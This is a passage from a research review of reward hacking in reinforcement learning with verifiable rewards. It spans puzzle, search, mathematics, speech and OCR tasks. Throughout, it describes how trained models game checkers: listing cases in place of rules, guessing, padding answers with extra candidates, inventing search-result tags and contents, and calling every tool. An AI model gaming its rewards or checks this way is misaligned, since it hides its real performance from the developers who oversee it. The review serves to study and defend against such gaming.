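GPT-5 Nano took the shortcut on 74% of the hardest puzzles. Of the 500 shortcuts in the table, 459 were in the two harder tiers, which suggests that models fall back on listing when they can't find a rule. Some answers were plain lists, and others were lists phrased as rules. For example, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, each identified by name. The researchers suggest that training may encourage models to conceal the exploit. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for a rule, so the model gave an answer that looked like one.

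### Did reinforcement learning cause it?

The researchers found no shortcuts in the models they class as trained without RLVR, and conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with it. Their classification of OpenAI's models is an assumption. Two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts.

The group's later *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* weakens the conclusion further. Of its 56 entries, which count each effort setting separately, 30 have no shortcuts, including reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only nine have more than ten shortcuts, eight from OpenAI models and one from OLMo-3.1. The shortcuts therefore look like the result of particular training runs, perhaps ones whose checkers had a similar gap, rather than of RLVR in general. GPT-5 Nano took 70 shortcuts at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high, so more reasoning does not always bring more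 shortcuts.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps each, one with the ordinary checker and one with the renaming checker. In the run with the ordinary checker, the scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250. The ordinary checker's score then kept rising while the renaming checker's score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the run with the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

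So training with an incomplete check was enough for the model to learn the shortcut, at least in one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle. The policy's real performance stalled but did not fall. The run therefore lacks the decline that Moya and colleagues treat as the signature of reward hacking, though it clearly counts as reward hacking under the behavioural definition.

Renaming the trains also prevents only one way of gaming the check. A policy could describe each eastbound train by its full set of cars and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would still pass after renaming, because the cars' colours and lengths don't change. Testing it on new trains would probably catch it. The near-zero gap in the second run means that the policy did not rely on names, but it doesn't quite show that the policy learned to find rules.

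### Right answers from bad reasoning

A policy can also earn full reward with faulty working, as in the rollout whose two multiplication errors cancelled out. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is by having a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model look for invalid steps in rollouts with correct final answers. In three models they had not yet trained, 20% to 40% of these rollouts were flawed, often because the model guessed or skipped part of the argument.

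Ding and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer-only reward. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct rollouts stayed at about 30%. In a second run, they scored flawed solutions as wrong. This model improved more slowly at first but later did better on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination than the model trained on answers alone. They conclude that flawed solutions help early in training, when the model can rarely produce sound ones, and hold it back later.

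Part of the harm comes from giving every token in a rollout the same advantage. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a step-by-step check of 1,000 Qwen3-8B solutions. In solutions with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and training would reinforce them. In solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were right, and training would discourage them.

*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) describes a way to detect guesses without judging any steps. It cuts off the last tenth of a correct rollout's reasoning and has the model write new endings. If these often lead to a different answer, the first nine tenths had not determined the answer. Short correct rollouts were less certain, so a reward that favours brevity may also favour guessing.

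Training doesn't reliably fix poor reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that a model's correct answers to questions it failed to learn rested on poor reasoning, which did not improve during training. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), an answer-only reward raised accuracy on questions about images from 51% to 54%, while the reasoning became less reliable. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) links some unexplained leaps in reasoning to answers the model seems to have recalled, though it reports only a correlation with memorisation.

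### Guessing

Exact match encourages guessing because "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. How often a guess succeeds depends on the number of possible answers. If a policy guesses blindly, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one right answer 90% of the time when the question has four options, but only 0.8% of the time when the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. GRPO strongly reinforces a lucky guess that is the only right answer in its group, even if the reasoning is poor.

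*Gazal-R1* (2025), a paper on a medical model trained on multiple-choice questions, warns that a model can reach the right letter through completely illogical reasoning. Still, blind guessing among four options is correct only 25% of the time on average, so a policy that can learn to reason will earn more reward by doing so. Guessing is most likely to persist on questions the policy can't learn to solve.

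Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, collected 3,528 solutions to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from eleven finished models. A panel of language models flagged any solution that replaced the essential step with a guess, a search or a half-remembered formula. It flagged 8.2% of the correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 44.1% of those from GPT-4.1, with the other models in between. The rate for all solutions, right or wrong, was 42% on one set of mathematics problems and 16% on a very difficult physics set. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers are easier to guess and check than the formulas the physics problems require.

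They call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts had found. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts had passed. With those error rates, it would overcount shortcuts whenever the true rate was below about 30%, so the rates for the stronger models may not be lower bounds. The panel's false-alarm rate must vary with the problems, since it flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy ones.

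What counts as a shortcut is also debatable. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to make it. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until it found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues classify this as a hack because the model searched instead of deriving the answer. But the multiplication proves the answer is right, because every whole number has only one prime factorisation.

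The study doesn't test whether reinforcement learning causes the shortcuts. Weaker models took more of them, and newer GPT and Gemini versions took fewer than older ones, although Claude Opus 4.8 took more than 4.7. The incentive to guess does matter. When the researchers told three strong models to derive the answer or decline, the models declined up to 22.5% of problems. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%.

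### Offering several answers

If a checker looks for the reference anywhere in the answer, a policy can name several candidates and be rewarded if any of them is correct. Designers of search models, which look up facts before answering, have used several rules looser than exact match. A substring test gives 1 if the answer contains the reference. Word recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The F1 score is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined word count of the answer and the reference. The table applies each rule to a question whose answer is "James Madison".

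| Answer | Exact match | Substring | Word recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Madison | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| James Madison, Thomas Jefferson | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ten two-word names, including James Madison | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| James Monroe | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Substring and recall rewards do not penalise extra names, and models have learned in training to pad their answers. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with a substring reward and found that it often wrote long answers with irrelevant material around the right one. Clay and colleagues' film task penalises extra text, which guards against this padding.

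The rambling did limited damage in Song and colleagues' experiment. Averaged over three test sets, the substring-trained model's answers contained the reference 59.5% of the time and matched it exactly 50.5% of the time, compared with 39.7% and 36.3% for a model trained with exact match. The substring reward was easier to game but still produced a more accurate model, probably because exact match rejected so many reasonable answers.

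Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem with word recall in *MaskSearch* and added a length penalty. It deducts 0.2 each time the answer's length doubles beyond eight times the reference's, up to 0.8. A policy can therefore list eight names, each about as long as the reference, without penalty, and the model trained this way did start listing candidates.

Models can also game rewards for tool calls. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes a model trained to use chemistry software and rewarded for the share of the necessary tools it called. The model learned to call every tool. Its F1 score for choosing tools was 32.82 out of 100, against 95.38 when the reward also penalised unnecessary calls.

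F1 discourages long lists, but it can still reward a short one. Suppose the policy assigns Madison and Jefferson a 50% chance each of being the right answer. Naming one of them scores 0.5 on average, while naming both scores 0.67 every time. With two candidates, naming both scores higher on average whenever the likelier one has less than a two-thirds chance of being right. This may help explain a result in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), where a Qwen model trained with exact match gave answers about 15% shorter than one trained with F1 and scored higher on both measures. However, Song and colleagues found F1 better than exact match, so it is still unclear which reward trains the better searcher.

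*ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that an exact-match reward led the policy to write very long answers to raise the chance of including the right one, but its checker was probably a substring test. A true exact-match test would have given those answers 0, because a long answer can't equal a short reference. The result therefore probably doesn't contradict the claim that exact match prevents this exploit. This explanation would also fit the shorter answers that exact match produced in the other two studies.

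In mathematics, the evidence for this route comes from testing checkers, not from training language models. For *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Jaideep Ray wrote a deliberately weak checker that accepts the first number in the output. It passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut that to 28, and a tighter numerical comparison cut it to 0. A simple search over ready-made answers, guided only by the weak checker's reward, ended with an average reward of 0.967, although only 15.4% of its answers were correct. The experiment shows that such a checker can be exploited, but not how often a language model would find the exploit.

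### Format credit

Many designs add a small reward for following the required format, which a policy can collect without solving the task. In the training logs from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, the run with F1 plus a format reward of 0.1 reached a highest average reward of 0.358 and a highest exact-match rate of 20.5%. With F1 alone, the figures were 0.314 and 21.9%. The run with the higher reward gave slightly fewer exact answers because well-formed wrong answers also earned credit.

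Under GRPO, credit for correct format usually affects training only while some rollouts in a group earn it and others don't. Wu and colleagues' reward for *MaskSearch* gives half of the total for format, so a well-formed wrong answer earns 0.5. Once every rollout in a group has the right format, the 0.5 is a constant that no longer affects the advantages, but it still makes the training curve look better than it should.

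The more serious problem is that a policy can fake the required format. Song and colleagues' model was supposed to send a query to a search engine and receive documents back, with special tags around each. It sometimes skipped the query, wrote the document tags itself and made up their contents. The researchers then tightened the format rules and deducted 2 points for a violation in the second stage of training. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) reports that models answering medical questions also left out the required reasoning or departed from the required structure.

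### Adapting to the checker without cheating

A policy can adapt to a quirk of the checker without hacking it, for example by learning to put its answer in a box. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether a correct checker would accept the same answer. If it would, the policy has only changed how it presents its answers. Policies did this when they learned to give shorter answers in search tasks scored by exact match, and when they learned to avoid a LaTeX symbol that was penalised by a fault planted in the checker.

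Some adaptations make the output worse but leave the answer right. For example, a model can insert repetitive words to get past a language detector and still do the sum correctly. This counts as hacking if the designer cared about the text as well as the answer.

Wrapping a wrong answer so that the parser accepts it would be hacking under any definition, but for well-built mathematics checkers this remains a theoretical risk. Ray found that Math-Verify accepted all ten test outputs that mentioned the right value in prose without marking it as the final answer, so a policy might be able to get credit by mentioning several values. However, accepting an unmarked right value is a fault only if the task requires a marked one, and Ray did not train a language model against the library.

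### When exact match is hard to game

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based checking as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". Huang and colleagues tested a similar claim on mathematics problems. The rule-based checker's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's marks throughout training. When they used a small language model that they had fine-tuned as a checker, its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's marks after about 450 iterations, and training eventually collapsed.

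The train puzzles don't contradict this result, because their checker doesn't use exact match. Most of the other exploits also relied on looser scoring, such as a substring test, word recall or separate credit for format. Exact match is hard to game when the question has one short answer that is difficult to guess, the answer key is correct, and the checker takes a single answer from a fixed place and compares all of it. Adding leniency weakens this protection, as with the tolerance that accepts 10,001 for 10,000.

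Even then, the protection covers only the answer. GPT-4o did not grade the reasoning, so Huang and colleagues' result can't rule out the kind of flawed reasoning that Ding and colleagues found.

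## How do models game word- and character-error rewards?

Edit-distance rewards give credit for partly right outputs, so a policy can raise its score by making some mistakes rather than others. We can work out which mistakes score best from the formulas for WER and CER, then check whether trained models favour them by examining their errors.

### When silence and guessing pay

An empty transcript has a WER of 1, because every word of the reference counts as a deletion. It therefore scores better than any output with an expected WER above 1. Suppose a recogniser samples four transcripts of a noisy recording. One is empty, and the others have WERs of 1.4, 1.6 and 2. With minus WER as the reward, GRPO gives the empty transcript an advantage of 1.39, which makes the model more likely to output an empty transcript.

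A transcript's WER can exceed 1 only if the transcript is longer than the reference, since an edit distance never exceeds the length of the longer sequence. A blank transcript has a WER of 1, so an invented sentence no longer than the reference scores at least as well, and better if some of its words happen to match in roughly the right places. WER therefore favours inventing text of about the right length over leaving the transcript blank.

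*Mega-ASR* (Xie, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a recording made far from the microphone. The recogniser Qwen3-ASR returned nothing and scored a WER of 100%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote fluent text unrelated to what the speaker had said, yet scored a better WER of 86.1%. Many users would prefer the blank, because they can see that something is missing. The example doesn't show what training on WER did to either model.

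Similar arithmetic applies to single words. Let q be the probability that the speaker said a word at some point, and p the probability that the recogniser's best guess is right. Leaving the word out adds q errors on average. Writing the guess adds 1 − p, because a wrong guess is a substitution if there was a word and an insertion if there wasn't. Guessing is therefore better when p + q is greater than 1. If the speaker certainly said something, even a wild guess is better than leaving the word out. If the sound may be only noise, with q = 0.5 and p = 0.3, leaving the word out is better.

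WER counts one error whether a model omits a word or guesses it wrongly, but under CER the penalty for a wrong guess depends on its spelling. If the speaker said "cat", leaving it out adds four character errors, including one for a space, while writing "elephant" adds six and writing "cap" adds one. A wrong guess can add more character errors than an omission only if it is longer than the missing word, and a guess that sounds similar adds far fewer. Recognisers tend to confuse words that sound alike, so CER probably encourages guessing more often than it discourages it.

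Neither measure accounts for meaning. If a speaker says "do not take the tablets with alcohol" and the recogniser drops "not", the WER is 1/7. Dropping "the" instead gives the same WER, and the same CER because both words have three letters. Alibaba's *Fun-ASR Technical Report* describes an extra reward for keywords, which either people or a language model pick out, though a list of names and technical terms would still leave out "not". Rewarding only the share of keywords that the model found tended to increase insertions, presumably because extra keywords weren't penalised, so the team also rewarded keyword accuracy.

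One of Xie and colleagues' rewards makes this problem slightly worse. It treats a substitution as minor if the two words have an edit similarity of at least 0.5, and counts it as 0.4 of an error. "Can" and "can't" have a similarity of 0.6, so substituting one for the other receives the smaller penalty even though it reverses the speaker's meaning.

### What happened to insertions and deletions

If models exploited the low penalty for outputting nothing, insertions would fall during training and deletions would rise. Amazon's eight-billion-parameter speech recogniser showed this pattern on distant-microphone recordings, where insertions fell steeply and deletions rose a little.

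Two other studies report error counts for recognisers before and after GRPO with 1 minus WER as the only reward. Kumar and colleagues tested their bank-call recogniser. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests an Alibaba recogniser on the company's own recordings. The table gives errors per 100 words.

| Recordings | Insertions before | Insertions after | Deletions before | Deletions after |
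|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank calls, model first fine-tuned on real calls | 2.99 | 1.98 | 2.13 | 2.50 |
| Bank calls, model first fine-tuned on synthetic speech | 24.79 | 8.60 | 2.55 | 3.66 |
| Alibaba, under 10 seconds | 2.51 | 2.61 | 2.25 | 2.04 |
| Alibaba, over 20 seconds | 2.72 | 3.05 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The bank calls fit the prediction, but the Alibaba recordings contradict it, because insertions rose there while deletions fell or stayed the same. The starting insertion rate can't explain the difference, since it was about the same for the Alibaba recogniser as for the one fine-tuned on real calls. The kind of insertion may matter more. The model fine-tuned on synthetic speech sometimes kept writing long after the speaker had stopped, which raises WER a lot. A model that rarely does this has less to gain from writing less. If it gives a high probability to a word having been spoken, guessing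 the word should improve its score, which would reduce deletions and might add a few insertions.

Even on the bank calls, whether deletions rise depends on which model is the baseline. The original recogniser, before any training on bank calls, made 5.68 deletions per 100 words. GRPO without the intermediate fine-tuning reduced this to 5.15 with synthetic speech and 3.50 with real calls. A model that output nothing would make 100 deletions per 100 words, and none of these models came close. The evidence suggests that WER training can make a recogniser less likely to add extra words, but not that it teaches the recogniser to output nothing.

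In Kumar and colleagues' comparison of rewards, training with CER led to more insertions and fewer deletions than training with WER. This result fits better with CER's small penalty for similar-sounding guesses than with its large penalty for long wrong guesses, which would be expected to make the policy leave words out.

### Penalties for repetition, invented text and the wrong language

Many developers add penalties to WER for obviously broken outputs. Some have seen these failures during reinforcement learning, some have seen them only in the starting model, and others add the penalties as a precaution.

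During training, Xie and colleagues saw some rollouts collapse into short, repeated phrases, so they set the WER part of the reward to 0 for any rollout with too many repeats. Removing this rule raised the error rate only slightly, from 7.35% to 7.46% on one set of noisy recordings and from 7.64% to 7.73% on another. Repetition is also a poor way to exploit WER, because each extra word counts as an insertion. These rollouts look more like a model failure than reward gaming.

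Training with WER as the only reward barely changed the error rates of Xie and colleagues' recogniser. Before reinforcement learning, they were 7.59% and 8.12% on the two sets. GRPO gave 7.73% and 8.11%, and DAPO gave 7.62% and 7.98%. Xie and colleagues observed that when WER exceeds about 30%, most errors are invented or missing passages rather than confused words, and the rewards within a group become too similar to learn from. On such recordings, their full reward therefore gives more weight to the transcript's length and to the longest sequence of words that the transcript and the reference share in the same order. The length term has to use the absolute difference in length, because if it penalised surplus words but rewarded missing ones, an empty transcript could score as much as a perfect one.

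The Fun-ASR team describes invented text as a common problem in recognisers built on language models, especially in noise. The team collected recordings on which its own model had already invented text before reinforcement learning. It also warns that the model may translate speech instead of transcribing it, and gives any output in the wrong language a reward of −1. A translation shares few words with the reference, so its WER is already high. But if the reward is 1 minus WER, clipped at 0, a translation and a blank transcript can get the same score, and the −1 puts the translation below the blank. The report doesn't show that training on WER caused either failure.

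Gao and colleagues also gave a reward of −1 to transcripts that were repeated, invented or translated. When they added this rule to the WER reward, insertions on the long recordings fell only from 3.05 to 3.01 per 100 words, and on the short ones they rose from 2.61 to 2.63. Training on recordings that were difficult for the recogniser helped more, reducing insertions on long recordings to 2.69. They report a much larger reduction from keyword rewards, to 0.86, but this figure may be a misprint. Given the total error rate, it would mean that substitutions rose to 4.42 per 100 words, although they stayed between 2.69 and 2.80 in every other experiment.

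A rule against repetition can also penalise a correct transcript. Wu, Han and colleagues, who trained a recogniser on two-person conversations, give −1 to an output that is more than twice the expected length, has too many repeats, or has fewer than half as many different tokens as tokens in total. If a speaker says "yeah, yeah, yeah, yeah" and each word is one token, the correct transcript has one distinct token in four and gets −1. A transcript with only two of the words passes the rule and scores a little under 0.5, so training would favour the incomplete version. Wu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning suppressed repetition and invented words on long, noisy segments, but they give no counts. The Fun-ASR team anticipated the problem and included recordings in which people really do repeat themselves at length, though this helps only if the reward can distinguish real repetition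 from false.

### Clear speech that listeners disliked

The evidence of gaming is much stronger in speech synthesis. The usual reward measures whether a recogniser can transcribe the artificial voice, but barely measures its prosody (the pitch, rhythm and phrasing that make speech sound natural).

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, tested the consequences in Korean. They trained Llasa-1B, a language model that writes speech as a sequence of sound tokens, on about 36,000 hours of Korean, then fine-tuned it on 18 hours of one woman's side of conversations with customers. For reinforcement learning, they used 1.6 million text prompts and the reward from Liu, Hu and colleagues, which combines CER with the recogniser's confidence in the correct text. They left the weights unchanged.

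To test the results, they synthesised 50 sentences from real call-centre conversations and measured CER by transcribing the synthesised speech with Whisper-large-v3. Twenty-seven listeners aged 20 to 60 also heard pairs of recordings without knowing which system had made them, and chose the one with more natural pitch and flow or declared a tie. The researchers converted the 596 votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

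| Model | CER | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.90% | 1150.1 |
| CER and recogniser probability | 2.20% | 753.7 |
| The same plus speaker similarity | 42.63% | 878.7 |
| Human preferences, round 1 | 5.80% | 1096.5 |
| Human preferences, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190.1 |
| Human preferences, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064.2 |

The model trained with the recogniser-based reward had the lowest CER of the nine systems compared, but also the lowest listener rating. It scored 396 points below the original model, which on the usual Elo scale means that listeners would choose the original about nine times in ten. The trained model's pitch varied less, and its speech sounded nearly monotone. If the task is to produce natural speech, this meets both definitions of reward hacking, because the measured score improved while naturalness declined.

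Shin and colleagues then added a reward for similarity between the synthetic voice and the target speaker's. Similarity rose, but the model began producing very long recordings and often didn't stop even after speaking the whole text. CER reached 42.63%. The researchers suggest that the model had partly hacked the reward. But the reward still included CER, and it combined its parts with a harmonic mean, which is low when any one part is low, so a recording with that many errors should get a low reward. They don't show that the total reward rose, and unstable training could also explain the result.

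The researchers then used human judgments instead. In each of three rounds, the model generated recordings and people chose the better one in 200 new pairs. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then made the chosen recordings more likely relative to the rejected ones, while keeping the model close to its state at the start of the round. Each round continued from the previous round's model. The second round produced the highest rating in the study. The researchers suspect that progress then stopped because the two recordings in a pair had become too similar for the model to learn much from the comparison.

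The evidence for this remedy is weaker than the evidence of harm. Only the second round beat the original model, by 40 points, equivalent to winning about 56% of comparisons. If the 596 votes were spread evenly across the 36 possible pairings of nine systems, each pairing got about 17, too few to establish so small a difference. All three rounds also had a higher CER than the original model. The paper describes DPO as restoring natural prosody, but the DPO rounds started from the original model rather than the monotone one, so they show that this kind of preference training avoided the collapse but not whether it can reverse one.

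The recogniser-based reward can also make speech sound more natural. Liu, Hu and colleagues used it to train another synthesiser, CosyVoice2, and tested the result with ten native speakers of each of four languages. Listeners found the speech more natural in all four, and the average rating in English rose from 4.22 to 4.43 out of 5. When the team trained Llasa-1B, the model the Korean study started from, listeners heard no significant improvement in naturalness.

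One possible reason is that Llasa-1B's tokens carry much of the acoustic detail, so training can alter more of the sound. CosyVoice2's tokens mainly represent what is said, and a separate model adds acoustic detail. The amount of training may also matter, since Liu, Hu and colleagues used only 4,000 sentences. Neither study varied these factors separately, so the cause is uncertain.

### Speech that slows down or stops early

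Speaking more slowly can also make a recording easier to transcribe. Gao and colleagues cite earlier reports that synthesisers slow down during reinforcement learning, and they add a reward to prevent this. The reward falls as a recording's length moves away from the median for its group. This counteracts any preference for slower recordings, but if the whole group has slowed down, the median is slow too and the reward does not restore the original speed.

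With this addition, their best method's WER fell from 3.38% to 3.33% in Chinese and from 5.40% to 5.28% in English. The team reports that it also prevented slowing, but gives no speed measurements. They also tried rewarding variation in pitch, which addresses the Korean problem more directly. Listeners liked this version best, although the paper gives no ratings and the WER was slightly higher. A policy might learn to earn this reward with pitch changes that don't suit the sentence.

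In these experiments too, some rollouts repeated tokens and never produced the token that ends a recording. With GRPO alone, the synthesiser improved on the original for the first 1,000 steps, then deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500.

A related reward that doesn't use WER or CER had the opposite effect and cut recordings short. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, trained CosyVoice 2 with a method called GOAT. Its reward is the probability that the original model gives to the whole sequence of sound tokens, raised to the power 1/T, where T is below 1. Training aims to make the model produce each sequence with a frequency proportional to this reward.

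A sequence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the sequence gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the first 25 tokens are about 14 times as probable as all 50. Stopping after 25 tokens would then give a higher reward if the end marker's probability at that point were above about 7%. With T at 0.5, the reward squares the probabilities, which increases the advantage of an early stop that is already more probable.

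Liu, Fang and colleagues observed this in training, when the token sequences abruptly became shorter and the audio ended too soon. They then started T at 1 and lowered it gradually, and raised and then reduced the learning rate during training. After these changes, the audio ended early much less often. On difficult Chinese sentences, with tokens sampled at random, the finished model had a CER of 6.53%, compared with 13.72% for the original. A CER reward would have penalised the missing speech directly.

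Averaging over the tokens removes this advantage for short sequences, but still rewards the most predictable output. Ren, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics*, use such an average to train a model that edits recorded speech, and warn that it could favour silence or repetition. Their reward is therefore 0 unless the WER is at most 0.2 and the length of the new passage is within 20% of the original's. They present this as a precaution and don't report seeing either failure.

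### Correct pages that lose marks

In document transcription, edit distance often penalises a correct transcription. *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) gives the example of a caption beside the main text. A transcription may reasonably put the caption before or after the main text, but the reference contains only one of these orders.

Suppose the reference has a 100-character caption followed by two 500-character paragraphs, and the reward is 1 minus the number of edits divided by the longer text's length. A page with the caption at the end is still correct, but it scores 0.82 because moving the caption takes about 200 edits, 100 to delete it and 100 to insert it again. A page with the caption between the paragraphs, where it interrupts the text, also takes about 200 edits and scores 0.82. A page that follows the reference's order but has 150 wrong characters scores 0.86, more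 than the correct page.

Formulas have a similar problem, because different LaTeX code can produce the same formula. For example, \frac{a}{b} and {a \over b} both print a over b, although about nine edits separate them. Changing the b to a 6 takes one edit and makes the formula wrong. Poznanski and colleagues show two real outputs, where the one whose code is closer to the reference prints the wrong formula and the other prints the right one.

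Small pass-or-fail tests replaced edit distance. A test might check that one paragraph follows another without interruption, that a table cell has the right neighbour, or that a formula looks the same when displayed. The reward is the share of tests passed, so a page that passes four of six gets 0.67. The paragraph test accepts a caption before or after the two paragraphs but rejects one between them.

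The examples show that edit distance can rank pages wrongly, but not that training on it produces a much worse model. Poznanski and colleagues didn't train a comparison model with edit distance. Their model, olmOCR 2, improved from 78.5 to 82.4 on their own benchmark when they added new synthetic data, reinforcement learning and averaging over six training runs. Infinity-Parser, whose published reward includes edit distance, scored 82.5 on the same benchmark, according to its developers. The benchmark should have favoured olmOCR 2, because it uses the same kinds of test as that model's reward.

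One reason may be that an unfair penalty does little harm if it applies to every rollout in a group. If all the rollouts put the caption at the end, they lose the same amount of reward, and GRPO still compares them on their other errors. If they put it in different places, training teaches the model the reference's convention, which is a matter of style unless the references are inconsistent.

Developers also disagree about what a correct page contains. The tests for olmOCR 2 reward leaving out headers and footers. *LightOnOCR* (2026) builds on the same method but rewards including them, to capture everything visible on the page. An edit-distance reward favours whichever choice the reference text follows, even if nobody has stated it as a rule.

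A reward with several parts risks rewarding empty pages. A score that deducts points for paragraphs in the wrong order gives full marks to a blank page, which has no paragraphs to misplace. Rangapur and colleagues tested each part of their reward against correct transcriptions before training, to make the reward hard to game. Twelve of its thirty-four parts penalise specific faults, such as merging two tables or splitting one.

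Other document models have similar safeguards. *LightOnOCR* penalises repetition loops, which it detects by measuring how much the text compresses. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that uses edit similarity for ordinary text but gives 0 to any output that fails to parse or exceeds the length limit. These rules show which failures the designers wanted to prevent, but they don't show that edit distance caused them.

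### Patches that look right

Textual similarity can reward a code patch that doesn't work. Suppose a program should admit people aged 18 or over, but its condition is "age > 18". The developers' patch changes this to "age >= 18". A policy writes "age <= 18" and copies everything else, which admits the wrong people. If both patches have 600 characters and differ in one, their SequenceMatcher similarity is 0.998. A working fix of the same length in another part of the program might share only 150 characters with the developers' patch and score 0.25. GRPO would reinforce the broken patch over the working one.

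It's unclear from Meta's SWE-RL experiments how often this happens, because the results don't show how many of the failed patches closely resembled the developers' versions. Similarity was a useful guide overall, since the similarity-trained model fixed far more of the test bugs than the original model. NVIDIA's threshold, which gave no reward for similarities below 0.5, wouldn't catch the reversed comparison, whose similarity is almost perfect.

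## How can one tell a real gain from a gamed or accidental one?

Since wrong outputs can earn high rewards, a rising reward doesn't show that a model has improved. The usual second check is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that the model doesn't train on. But benchmark scores can rise even when the reward carries no information about which answers are right.

### Gains from coin tosses

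Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and replaced the correct reward with worse ones. The random reward was 1 or 0 for each rollout, decided by coin toss. The format reward was given for any boxed answer, right or wrong. For the wrong-key reward, they kept only problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

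| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| Wrong keys | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

Other model families gained little from random rewards or got worse. The OLMo2 models, for instance, improved substantially only with correct rewards. Qwen's gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. The 2025 exam's questions are newer than the models' training data. On that exam, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

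GRPO compares each rollout with its group, so under random rewards a rollout's advantage averages zero whatever its quality. Even if most of the rewarded rollouts happen to be right, that doesn't explain a gain, because most of the penalised ones are then right too.

### Clipping and old habits

Shao and colleagues' explanation starts with clipping, GRPO's limit on how far training can move a token's probability before the next batch of rollouts. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move freely between 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.6, rewards no longer raise the probability, but penalties still lower it. Below 0.4, penalties no longer lower it, but rewards still raise it. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can take effect, and it favours increases, so clipping can strengthen the model's existing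 habits even when the rewards are noise.

One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Simply making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, but the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points. Code doesn't explain all the gains, though, because the wrong-key reward produced the same MATH-500 gain when the researchers also withheld reward from answers containing "python".

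When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, random rewards brought no robust improvement in 650 steps. Repeated runs without clipping were erratic, and some improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, but the abstract they revised in February 2026 presents clipping as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, the upper limit affected only about 0.1% of tokens. Training without clipping often improved the model, and training with it sometimes made the model worse. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is less decisive than it looks because it ignores direction. Under random rewards the ordinary part averages out to about zero,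 so a small push that always goes the same way could still add up. The improvements without clipping are better evidence against Shao and colleagues' account.

### Test questions the model had seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's pretraining data contained the test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them generate the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

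This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500, but it doesn't prove that memorisation caused the gains. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards gave unstable results with marginal gains at most, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

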